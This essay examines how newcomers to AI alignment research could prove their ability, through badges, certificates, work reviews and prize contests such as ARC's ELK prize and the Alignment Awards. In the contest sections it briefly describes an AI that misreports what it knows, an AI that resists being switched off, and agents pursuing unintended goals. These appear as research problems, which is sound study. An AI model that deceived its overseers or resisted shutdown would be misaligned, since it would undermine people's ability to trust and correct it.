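The most advanced tests bring back the gatekeepers that badges were supposed to replace. The author imagines that the test at the top of the alignment graph would require candidates to convince three to five leading researchers that their plan will work. The author also wants to screen out people who would use their new skills to make AI more powerful rather than safer. Their first ideas for doing this, which they admit took three minutes, include an interview with a prominent person and an in-person fellowship in one of effective altruism's main centres. The programmer in Nairobi lacks the access she would need for either.

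### Whether small skills add up

The author claims only that if other alignment researchers have accepted someone's attempts at many different small tasks over a long period, that should count as at least some evidence that the person can do research. This is hard to disagree with, but there is a dispute over how much evidence it would be.

One objection is that nobody knows what the basics of such a young field are. The author replies that people never start from zero, and that even theorists and those who study the insides of models must share some knowledge. In the author's view, a graph that people can revise would help them find it. This seems right for tools such as statistics and programming, but less convincing for judgement, where the field's disagreements are.

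Skills that are easy to separate from research also tend to be far from its hardest parts, so someone could pass every test of them and still never choose a question worth answering. Another newcomer, who wanted to practise alignment research as deliberately as a pianist practises scales, thought textbook problems in mathematics and physics were the best fit.

Blackbelt could produce useful evidence about this. The author says that if people hold all the prerequisites for a skill and still can't pass its test, either the graph is missing something or someone approved them too generously. So if 100 people had every prerequisite for reproducing a published result and only 20 ever managed it, the designers would know to look for a missing skill.

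The designers would find it harder to spot an unnecessary prerequisite. People can't attempt a test until they have its prerequisites, so there would be no record of how people without them would do. Blackbelt lets established experts skip prerequisites, but comparing them with ordinary candidates is hardly fair. The designers would need to let some ordinary candidates skip them too, for the same reason that a fellowship should admit a few people at random.

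### What course certificates show

Some newcomers already have a simple public record, their course certificates. BlueDot Impact, for example, gives certificates to people who complete its online courses, in which they read about AI safety and discuss it in small groups. A certificate is evidence of interest and some persistence, and its holder has probably met the field's main ideas. It is weak evidence of research potential, because participants don't have to outperform others to get one.

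The closest available test comes from cohort 10.0 of MATS, whose applicants selected the kinds of AI safety engagement they had, such as a structured course or a research programme. The number of kinds they selected hardly helped predict whom mentors would rank. Its AUC was 0.53 among all 2,203 applicants, with a plausible range from 0.50 to 0.55, and 0.52 among empirical applicants in Stage 3. The length of time applicants had been involved was a slightly better predictor, with an AUC of 0.60, but only 1,235 applicants gave a usable answer.

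This result is weak evidence against badges. Counting the kinds of engagement gives a short reading group the same weight as a demanding programme, and ranks a person with one substantial project below a person with three superficial activities. MATS also can't easily look at particular courses, because a fault in the form swapped the follow-up questions about courses and research programmes. The result does suggest that collecting more certificates won't help an outsider much. MATS recommends instead asking applicants what they built, published or contributed, which is closer to the last row of the invented profile.

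### Why a funder would trust a new badge

Even an excellent badge doesn't help its holder if funders ignore it. Economists have run several experiments on whether employers respond to certificates held by workers they don't know.

*Job Search and Hiring with Limited Information about Workseekers' Skills* (Carranza, Garlick and colleagues, 2022) studied 6,891 young jobseekers in Johannesburg, most of whom had no university education and had never held a long-term job. All took six tests, including numeracy, communication and planning. One group then received certificates showing whether they had scored in the top, middle or bottom third on each test. The certificates carried the jobseeker's name and identity number, and the logos of the World Bank and Harambee, a well-known South African organisation that matches young people with employers.

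Three to four months later, the employment rate in this group was 5 percentage points (17%) higher than in a control group that never learned its results, and weekly earnings were 34% higher. Another group received its results on a certificate with no name or logo. Its members changed their beliefs about their skills and their job search in much the same way, but they were no more likely than the control group to be employed. This suggests that most of the benefit came from employers believing the certificate. A badge from an unknown website would be more like the certificate without a name or logo.

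Carranza and colleagues also sent employers real jobseekers' applications, some with certificates attached. When only one application for a vacancy included a certificate, it was 11% more likely to lead to an interview. The advantage disappeared as more applications included one. The same might happen at a fellowship with a fixed number of places. The first outsiders with a respected badge would stand out, but once most applicants had it, earning it would take work without helping them stand out.

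*The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market* (Athey and Palikot, 2024) reports an experiment with 880,000 people who had earned certificates on Coursera, an online education platform, and who lacked a degree or lived in a developing country. Half of them, chosen at random, got reminders to add the certificate to their LinkedIn profile and a way to do it in two clicks. Both groups had taken the same sorts of courses, so a difference in skills can't explain the results.

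Among the roughly 40,000 participants who had given Coursera their LinkedIn address, the reminders raised the share displaying a certificate by 2.8 percentage points and the share reporting a new job within about a year from 17% to 18%. People whose backgrounds made them less likely to find work benefited more. Athey and Palikot estimate that displaying the certificate raised the chance of a new job by 24 points for those who did so because of the reminder, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to almost 50. That would be a huge effect for what was usually a single online course, and the estimate is much less certain than the finding that reminders helped a little.

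### A review of real work

*Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2014) reports the experiment that comes closest to a work sample. On the freelance marketplace oDesk, 3,767 people applied for a data-entry job of up to ten hours at $3 an hour or less (Pallais, 2013, the working-paper version). Amanda Pallais hired 952 of them at random and used the rest as the control group.

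She gave everyone who did the work a public rating out of five, based on measures such as their speed and accuracy. Half of those hired could receive only a brief comment that it had been a pleasure working with them. The other half could receive a detailed one, covering speed, accuracy, instructions and whether they had met the deadline. These were the outcomes over the next two months, not counting her own job:

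| | Not hired | Hired, brief review | Hired, detailed review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who found work | 12% | 30% | About the same as with a brief review |
| Novices' average earnings | $10 | $27 | About the same as with a brief review |
| Experienced workers who found work | 55% | 53% | 69% |
| Experienced workers' average earnings | $121 | $101 | $187 |

One ordinary review nearly tripled novices' employment and earnings. The gain evidently came from the review itself, since the job was too short to teach them much. Other employers could see that Pallais had hired them as soon as they began, but the novices and experienced workers she hired got no more outside jobs than the control group until their ratings appeared.

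Detailed reviews helped some workers and hurt others. Among workers rated four or five, revealing that they had met the deadline raised their average earnings by $24, while revealing that they had missed it lowered them by $35. A record can help good performers this much only if it can also hurt poor ones. Pallais's ethics committee was uneasy about that harm and let her write detailed comments only for people with high ratings.

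oDesk also had something very like badges. Workers could take 40-minute multiple-choice tests in about 300 subjects and post their scores. The novices in the experiment had already passed an average of 2.7 of these tests, yet only 12% of those Pallais didn't hire found any work in two months. She suggests that tests may fail to capture dedication and enthusiasm. The comparison isn't a trial of the tests, because novices without them might have done even worse. But it suggests that a review of real work adds a good deal to a page of test scores, even when the work is only typing up old census records.

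### Why research is harder to certify

All of these certificates helped people about whom employers knew little else. Outsiders in alignment are in a similar position, so the results are encouraging for them. But Pallais could count the errors in a spreadsheet within a week, and any employer who wanted data entry would care about the same things. Two alignment mentors may disagree about whether a project was worth doing, so one mentor's praise may mean little to the other.

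Employers hiring for entry-level work also mostly need somebody competent, whereas a fellowship is meant to find the best few per cent. In the earlier pool of 2,000 applicants, 100 were outstanding. If 90 of them and 510 of the other applicants had a badge, 15% of badge holders would be outstanding, compared with 5% of all applicants. The badge would be a useful first screen, but mentors would still have to choose among 600 people. A much harder badge would narrow the choice further, but it would take longer to earn and would probably need expert judges.

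Mistakes are also more serious in alignment. An oDesk employer who trusts a misleading review loses a few dollars and some time, but an alignment mentor may lose a summer. Funders would therefore want to see how earlier badge holders turned out before relying on a new badge, but that evidence won't exist until some funder has supported badge holders without it. An established programme could solve this by issuing the badge itself, accepting it in place of a reference, and publishing how the holders performed.

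Pallais explains why individual employers try out too few novices. The employer bears the cost of the trial, but once the review is public, other employers can hire the good novices, so workers get much of the benefit through higher pay. Novices could make up for this by accepting very low pay, but *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025) reports that few do. Novice freelancers think employers take a low price as a sign of low quality, and they are unsure of their own ability. Free labour may not appeal to alignment organisations either, because someone has to supervise it. One experienced professional who offered to volunteer in AI safety found it hard to get in.

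A foundation that supports the whole field has a better reason to pay, because it benefits wherever a good researcher ends up. Pallais spent $16.64 on the average hire, or about $16,000 in total. A 40-hour alignment project at $25 an hour would cost $1,000 a person, so trying out 200 outsiders would cost $200,000 plus the reviewers' time. Each outsider could leave with a detailed public review by a researcher whose name funders recognise. Such a review would be closer to what worked on oDesk than a badge for writing backpropagation. It would also be much harder to earn by pasting in a model's answer if the reviewer had talked to the candidate every week.

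## Contests and tournaments

Anyone can enter a contest, whereas an outsider has to be taken on by somebody before they can earn a detailed review of a real project. The organiser publishes a problem, and the people who send in the best answers get a prize and some attention.

### How a contest differs from a test

A fellowship can give its test to every applicant, but contest entrants select themselves. They have heard of the contest, think they have a chance and can spare the time. Someone with a good idea can enter without first persuading anyone that they deserve a hearing, but the organiser learns nothing about the able people who never entered.

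Organizers can also pose an unsolved problem and so ask directly for new ideas, which are hard to measure with tests. But judges then have to decide how much a partial answer is worth, and a good researcher may work on the problem for a month, find that every approach fails, and have nothing to submit.

Contests usually reward only the top entries, so entrants have a reason to gamble. Suppose a careful approach always scores 60 points, while a wild one scores 90 points one time in ten and 10 points otherwise. The careful approach is much better on average (60 points against 18). But if 30 other entrants try the wild approach, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them scores 90, so the careful entrant almost never wins. An organiser hoping for a rare breakthrough may be happy with this, but it is a poor way to find people who do reliable work.

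### How much of winning is luck

Suppose an entry's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the entrant's ability, and both follow a bell curve. The best of 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. As with recommendation letters, the best estimate of ability is the correlation times the score, which puts the winner's ability only about 1.25 standard deviations above average. The rest of the lead is luck, such as a sympathetic judge or an idea that happened to work. The most able entrant would win only about one time in ten.

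More entrants help a little, and more rounds help a lot:

| Contest | Correlation of score with ability | Expected ability of winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 entrants, one round | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 entrants, one round | 0.50 | 1.62 |
| 100 entrants, average of two rounds | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| 100 entrants, average of four rounds | 0.76 | 1.90 |
| 100 entrants, average of ten rounds | 0.88 | 2.20 |

Adding a second round helps about as much as having ten times as many entrants. The organiser could limit the second round to the top 20 from the first, because whoever would have the best average over two rounds has about a 97% chance of being among them.

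Holding several rounds reduces the effect of luck only if the luck in each round is independent, which requires a new problem and preferably new judges each time. Having more judges read the same entry averages out their disagreements, but the entrant's luck in hitting on a good idea remains.

### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which then had two researchers, offered prizes for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows. In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief swaps the diamond and tampers with the camera, the AI may know this when a person watching the screen does not. People can train the AI only on cases they understand, so it may learn to report what a person would believe, which gives the same answers in training as telling the truth.

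The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no solution to compare entries with, so it tested them against counterexamples. According to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a training method that survived every counterexample published so far was worth $5,000, even if ARC could break it with a new one. A promising idea that ARC had not considered could earn up to $50,000. Once ARC published a counterexample to an entry, later entries had to survive that one too.

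Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated the experience they needed. ARC described the contest more broadly, saying it wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute and was willing to pay for ideas it had already had.

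ARC's contest received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. Several proposals contained ideas that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. That is disappointing for anyone who hoped for a solution, but not for a recruiter, because a stranger who works out in a few evenings what full-time researchers have considered over several months has shown research potential.

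ARC admitted that its standards had differed slightly between the first and second halves of the contest, and warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value. One entrant who received an honourable mention argued that the published counterexample didn't apply to his idea. ARC replied that it might have misunderstood the proposal, then raised a different objection. Most losing entrants wouldn't have had such an exchange.

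The winners included newcomers and insiders. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers the first 30 proposals, from 25 people. It announces $70,000 for eight people but lists only seven different names, because one appears twice.

Sam Marks won the largest of these awards, $20,000. He was doing a doctorate in pure mathematics at Harvard, which he finished in 2023 (Marks, *Samuel Marks*). MATS lists him in its summer 2022 cohort and reports that he now leads a safety research team at Anthropic (MATS, *Sam Marks*). This is close to the ideal outcome of a contest, though MATS would probably have been interested in a Harvard mathematician anyway.

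Jacob Hilton, now ARC's executive director, won twice, once with a partner. His success is not clear evidence that the contest finds people the field would otherwise miss. He had also worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, so people in the field could have judged him without a prize.

Karnofsky submitted proposals that would have won $15,000 if board members had been eligible. He had almost no formal technical education and spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. This suggests that an entrant didn't need a degree in the subject, but he had spent a lot of time discussing AI safety with ARC's head. A co-author of ARC's report on the problem described her own conversations with ARC's head as an unfair advantage. Anonymous judging couldn't remove that advantage, because such conversations affect the quality of the entry.

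### The Alignment Awards

*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 to anyone who could make progress on either of two problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was the shutdown problem, how to design a useful AI that neither resists being switched off nor tries to bring it about. Open Philanthropy contributed $75,000 for the contest on the shutdown problem.

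After the organisers removed duplicates, there were 52 entries on goal misgeneralisation and 63 on shutdown. Each had a 500-word summary and an attachment. Junior researchers scored every entry from 0 to 100 on understanding of the problem, progress towards a solution and awareness of the solution's limits, with progress counting double. The 15 best entries then went to Nate Soares, John Wentworth and Richard Ngo, all established researchers, and two of them read each of these.

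This formula suits the search for research potential quite well. An entry with 80 for understanding, 20 for progress and 80 for awareness of limits scores 50, the same as one with 50 for everything. Somebody who sees clearly why their own idea falls short can therefore reach the second round. Similarly, Wentworth thought one winner's proposal wasn't particularly promising, but that its author understood one part of the problem unusually well.

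According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, seven entries won between $5,000 and $16,000 each. The prizes total $61,000, so the organisers withheld much of the advertised sum.

Elliott Thornley won the largest prize, for work on the shutdown problem. He proved theorems about why the problem is hard and proposed training agents to have no preference between being switched off earlier and later. One judge later recalled his entry as far better than any other in either contest. Thornley was a philosopher at Oxford and had been a fellow at the Center for AI Safety, so he had some connections in the field. He went on to develop the idea in *The Shutdown Problem*, and *Elliott Thornley* lists him as a researcher at MIT who works mainly on the same problem. In his case the contest identified a lasting research direction as well as an able person.

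Another prize went to a team led by Ethan Perez, an adviser to the contest, for a paper on using language models to write tests of other models. The organisers gave his share of the money to his three co-authors, but the award did not uncover any hidden talent.

The most interesting result for outsiders is Jan Betley's honourable mention, worth $1,000. MATS's *Jan Betley* describes him as a software developer of more than ten years who moved into AI safety in 2023. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations. The paper appeared at one of the main machine-learning conferences.

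Betley also took part in two training programmes, and the contest may not have influenced his career. But his entry gave some evidence of his ability at a time when his CV showed only software jobs, and a recruiter who looked only at the prize winners would have missed him. Luck affects the order of the top entries so much that the runners-up deserve almost as much attention as the winner.

One commenter thought the contest's judges would put off machine-learning researchers, because the panel included no senior member of their profession. The organisers answered that they weren't trying to attract established researchers. They agreed that precise grading criteria and more varied judges would be better, all else being equal, but thought nobody had yet defined these problems well enough to grade answers precisely.

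### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize did have precise criteria. Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones, and entrants had to find important tasks on which they do worse. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* offered a grand prize of $100,000 and another $150,000 in smaller prizes. Entrants submitted a set of questions, which the organisers could run on models of different sizes to see whether performance fell as size increased. The organisers also used several series of models they had held back, so that an entrant couldn't win by finding a quirk of one company's models.

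The contest ran from June to October 2022. *Inverse Scaling Prize* reports 43 submissions and four prizes in the first round, and the second round brought seven more prizes. No submission was good enough for the grand prize or a Second Prize, so all 11 were Third Prizes, the lowest tier. *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* counts just over 80 unique submissions across both rounds, while *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper that came out of the contest, counts 99. At least 11% of submissions therefore won a prize.

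Entrants didn't need to be known to anybody. The paper lists one author only as "The Floating Droid", presumably one of the prize winners. The organisers could check the entry by running it, which is an advantage over a written proposal, where the author's name or style may influence a judge. There doesn't seem to be any published follow-up on what the winners did next.

Even a precise criterion can measure an effect that doesn't last. Researchers later tried the 11 winning tasks on a larger Google model, PaLM. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, and rose throughout on one. Someone from the prize objected that an early version of this work had changed the tasks, for instance by including a worked example that gave models a large hint. The researchers revised their paper, but the published version includes the six reversals.

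A commenter also pointed out that the four winning tasks in the first round showed failures of ability, not alignment. The organisers wanted to find cases in which training teaches dangerous behaviour, but they could score only whether accuracy fell as models grew. Clever entrants could meet that criterion without discovering anything dangerous. This may not matter much for judging research potential, because finding a surprising weakness in a model still takes skill.

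### Recent contests and hackathons

Machine scoring also lets a contest accept far more entries than human judges could handle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a contest, unconnected with the Alignment Research Center, in which programs solve visual puzzles that people can do without training. It drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. Judging those entries by hand, at 30 minutes each, would take nearly four years of full-time work. The organisers also gave prizes for papers, which people had to read, and received 90 submissions.

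Such contests usually reward making AI more capable, because capability is easier to score than safety. OpenAI used one, Parameter Golf, for recruiting in spring 2026. Entrants had ten minutes of training time on eight powerful chips to produce the best language model they could fit in 16 megabytes. OpenAI said it planned to hire a small group of early-career researchers and that the contest could help exceptional entrants stand out. Entries were public, so people could build on each other's code. This helps progress but makes the final ranking harder to interpret, because the last person to improve the record may have contributed very little of the work behind it.

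Alignment contests can also use concrete criteria. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, offered a bounty for reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. It received 295 submissions and rewarded nine. Judges could check an example by rerunning it. Entrants needed patience and a good sense of where a model might misbehave.

Apart Research, another nonprofit, runs weekend hackathons in which teams take an AI safety project from an idea to a short report. A weekend's work reveals little about anyone, and a team's report reveals even less about its individual members. But Apart invites promising teams to continue their projects with support after the event, so it can use the hackathon as a quick first round and judge people on several months of work. This is similar to Neel Nanda's selection process, but entering takes less effort and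 the first stage is less reliable.

### Language models as judges

If language models could judge written proposals reliably, organisers of contests now judged by hand could run them as often as they liked. In 2023 someone tested whether GPT-4 could identify the human judges' choices in the Alignment Awards from the 500-word summaries.

The experimenter first showed GPT-4 one entry at a time. After much adjustment, the best set of instructions led GPT-4 to pick the top entry on goal misgeneralisation in seven of ten runs. With the same instructions, it never picked the top entry in ten runs on the shutdown contest. The instructions evidently fit the goal misgeneralisation entries but had not taught the model to recognise good research.

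A knockout tournament, in which GPT-4 compared two summaries at a time and the one it chose advanced, gave the opposite pattern. In the shutdown contest, Thornley's entry won five of ten tournaments and reached the semi-finals in three more. In the goal misgeneralisation contest, the top entry never won a tournament. The judge who remembered Thornley's entry as far ahead of the others suggested that the results differed because the goal misgeneralisation contest had no such clear winner.

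The knockout format made the task harder than necessary. With 63 entries, the best one has to win about six matches in a row. To win half of all tournaments, it must win each match about 89% of the time. If GPT-4 picked it in 70% of its matches, which would be respectable for a judge of research, the entry would win only 12% of tournaments and have a 29% chance of winning none in ten. The result of no wins in ten is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 couldn't tell good entries from bad. An organiser would learn more by comparing every entry with many others and counting its wins.

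There were only two contests, though, and ten GPT-4 runs on the same entries aren't independent. The experimenter also had reason to question what GPT-4 was responding to. Given the first 330 words of a prize-winning science-fiction story, it predicted that the writer would be an amazing alignment researcher.

Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and later work has judged them by experimental results, a better criterion than judges' opinions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would do better when tried. Existing models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance, but a version of GPT-4.1 that the team trained for the task was right 77% of the time. On a set of language-processing ideas, the trained model scored 64% and human experts scored 49%. A model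 that agreed perfectly with experts would be of little use as a judge if the experts can't predict which ideas will work.

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* describes a contest for better ways of assessing research at scale. Scientists published just under four million papers in 2000 and more than ten million in 2024, and the number of reviewers has not kept up. The Center expects AI-generated research to widen this gap, until evaluating research limits the growth of knowledge more than producing it does. An open alignment contest with a large prize could likewise attract thousands of machine-written entries that nobody has thought about.

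An organiser could sensibly use a model to remove irrelevant entries and suggest which of the rest deserve a second reading, as long as people also read a random sample of the rejected ones.

### Tournaments that found lasting ability

Forecasting tournaments provide the best evidence that a contest can identify people who go on performing well. In a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, the Good Judgment Project asked thousands of volunteers to estimate the probability of events such as elections and conflicts. After the first year, it selected the most accurate 2% and called them superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* (Barbara Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that they stayed well ahead in the next two years, whereas they should have fallen back towards the average if they had mainly been lucky.

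The organisers had also put the superforecasters into teams with each other, and the paper gives this better environment as one explanation for their later success. As with fellowships, being selected may have caused some of that success. But forecasting has a large advantage over a single research contest, because each person answers many questions. If the score on one question correlated at just 0.2 with skill, the average score over 100 unrelated questions would correlate at 0.90. An alignment researcher who entered one contest a month would need more than eight years to complete 100.

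Olympiads come closer to research. In the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students solve six problems over two days for a maximum of 42 points. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule (2020) traced the later careers of 4,711 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations. At that rate, someone who scored ten points higher would have about 29% more publications and 55% more citations. The relationship is this strong even though every contestant had already made a national team, which narrows the range of ability in the sample.

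The study is also relevant to Yudkowsky's doubts about legible geniuses. Olympiad scores predict success in mathematical research, even though olympiad problems have known solutions and a time limit and research problems have neither. But success in mathematics is fairly legible too, since other mathematicians can check a proof. The study can't show that olympiad medallists would be good at choosing problems in alignment.

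Agarwal and Gaule also found, more importantly for outsiders, that contestants from low-income countries published 34% less and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same score. They may well have been the more talented group, because they reached that score with less training. Some presumably chose careers outside mathematics for good reasons, but many probably lacked the money or contacts to continue. An assessor who looked at publications would rank them lower, even though their olympiad scores showed what they could do at 18. A contest that sends a talented student in a poor country a cheque and a certificate may change little unless a fellowship or job follows.

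Some evidence also suggests that contests favour people from other fields. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions. More than 12,000 scientists took an interest, and judges assessed the solutions without knowing who had written them. Solvers were more likely to win the further their own field was from the problem's.

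This doesn't mean that a chemist is usually better at biology than a biologist, because companies tend to post problems that their own specialists have failed to solve, so the obvious approaches have often already failed. People from distant fields also probably enter only when they recognise something familiar in the problem, while specialists may enter routinely. Both explanations would apply to alignment too, which suggests that a contest can find useful people whom a programme would reject for lacking relevant experience, as the scoring formula at MATS tended to do.

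### Unpaid effort and judges' time

Most people who enter a contest are paid nothing. A researcher at ARC thought that a promising newcomer with a technical background might need about 30 hours to understand ELK and produce a decent proposal. The prize money averaged almost $1,400 per proposal, or about $46 an hour if each took 30 hours. But 141 of the 197 proposals earned nothing, and at 30 hours each they would represent more than 4,000 hours of unpaid work.

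For the same $274,000, ARC could have paid 274 people for 40 hours each at $25 an hour. That would have been fairer to people who can't afford to work without guaranteed pay, but ARC would have had to choose them in advance and supervise them. The contest let people decide whether to continue, and many would have discovered within a few hours that the problem didn't suit them. Entrants may also have learned something useful. One Alignment Awards participant thought that contest was worthwhile because it forced them to read more about alignment.

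Judges' time is harder to replace than money. Holding several rounds reduces the role of luck, and an earlier AI Alignment Prize held four between 2017 and 2019. The rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to LessWrong, the forum that hosted the prize. The forum's summary lists the organisers' time and the prize's lack of prestige as bottlenecks.

Under *Announcement*, the post that named the last winners, a commenter suggested another reason for the decline. Perhaps 30 people had tried early on, seen how polished the winning entries were and concluded that they couldn't compete. The commenter had felt this way in the second round. If this explanation is right, repeated rounds may fail in practice because the people who were unlucky the first time don't come back.

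Organisers could help by telling entrants more than whether they had won. Someone who came 12th of 60 with a high mark for understanding has good reason to try again, but may give up after an email that lists only the winners. The Alignment Awards judges produced such marks for every entry. With the entrant's permission, an organiser could also pass these marks to fellowships, which could then take a near miss into account when judging applicants they have never met.
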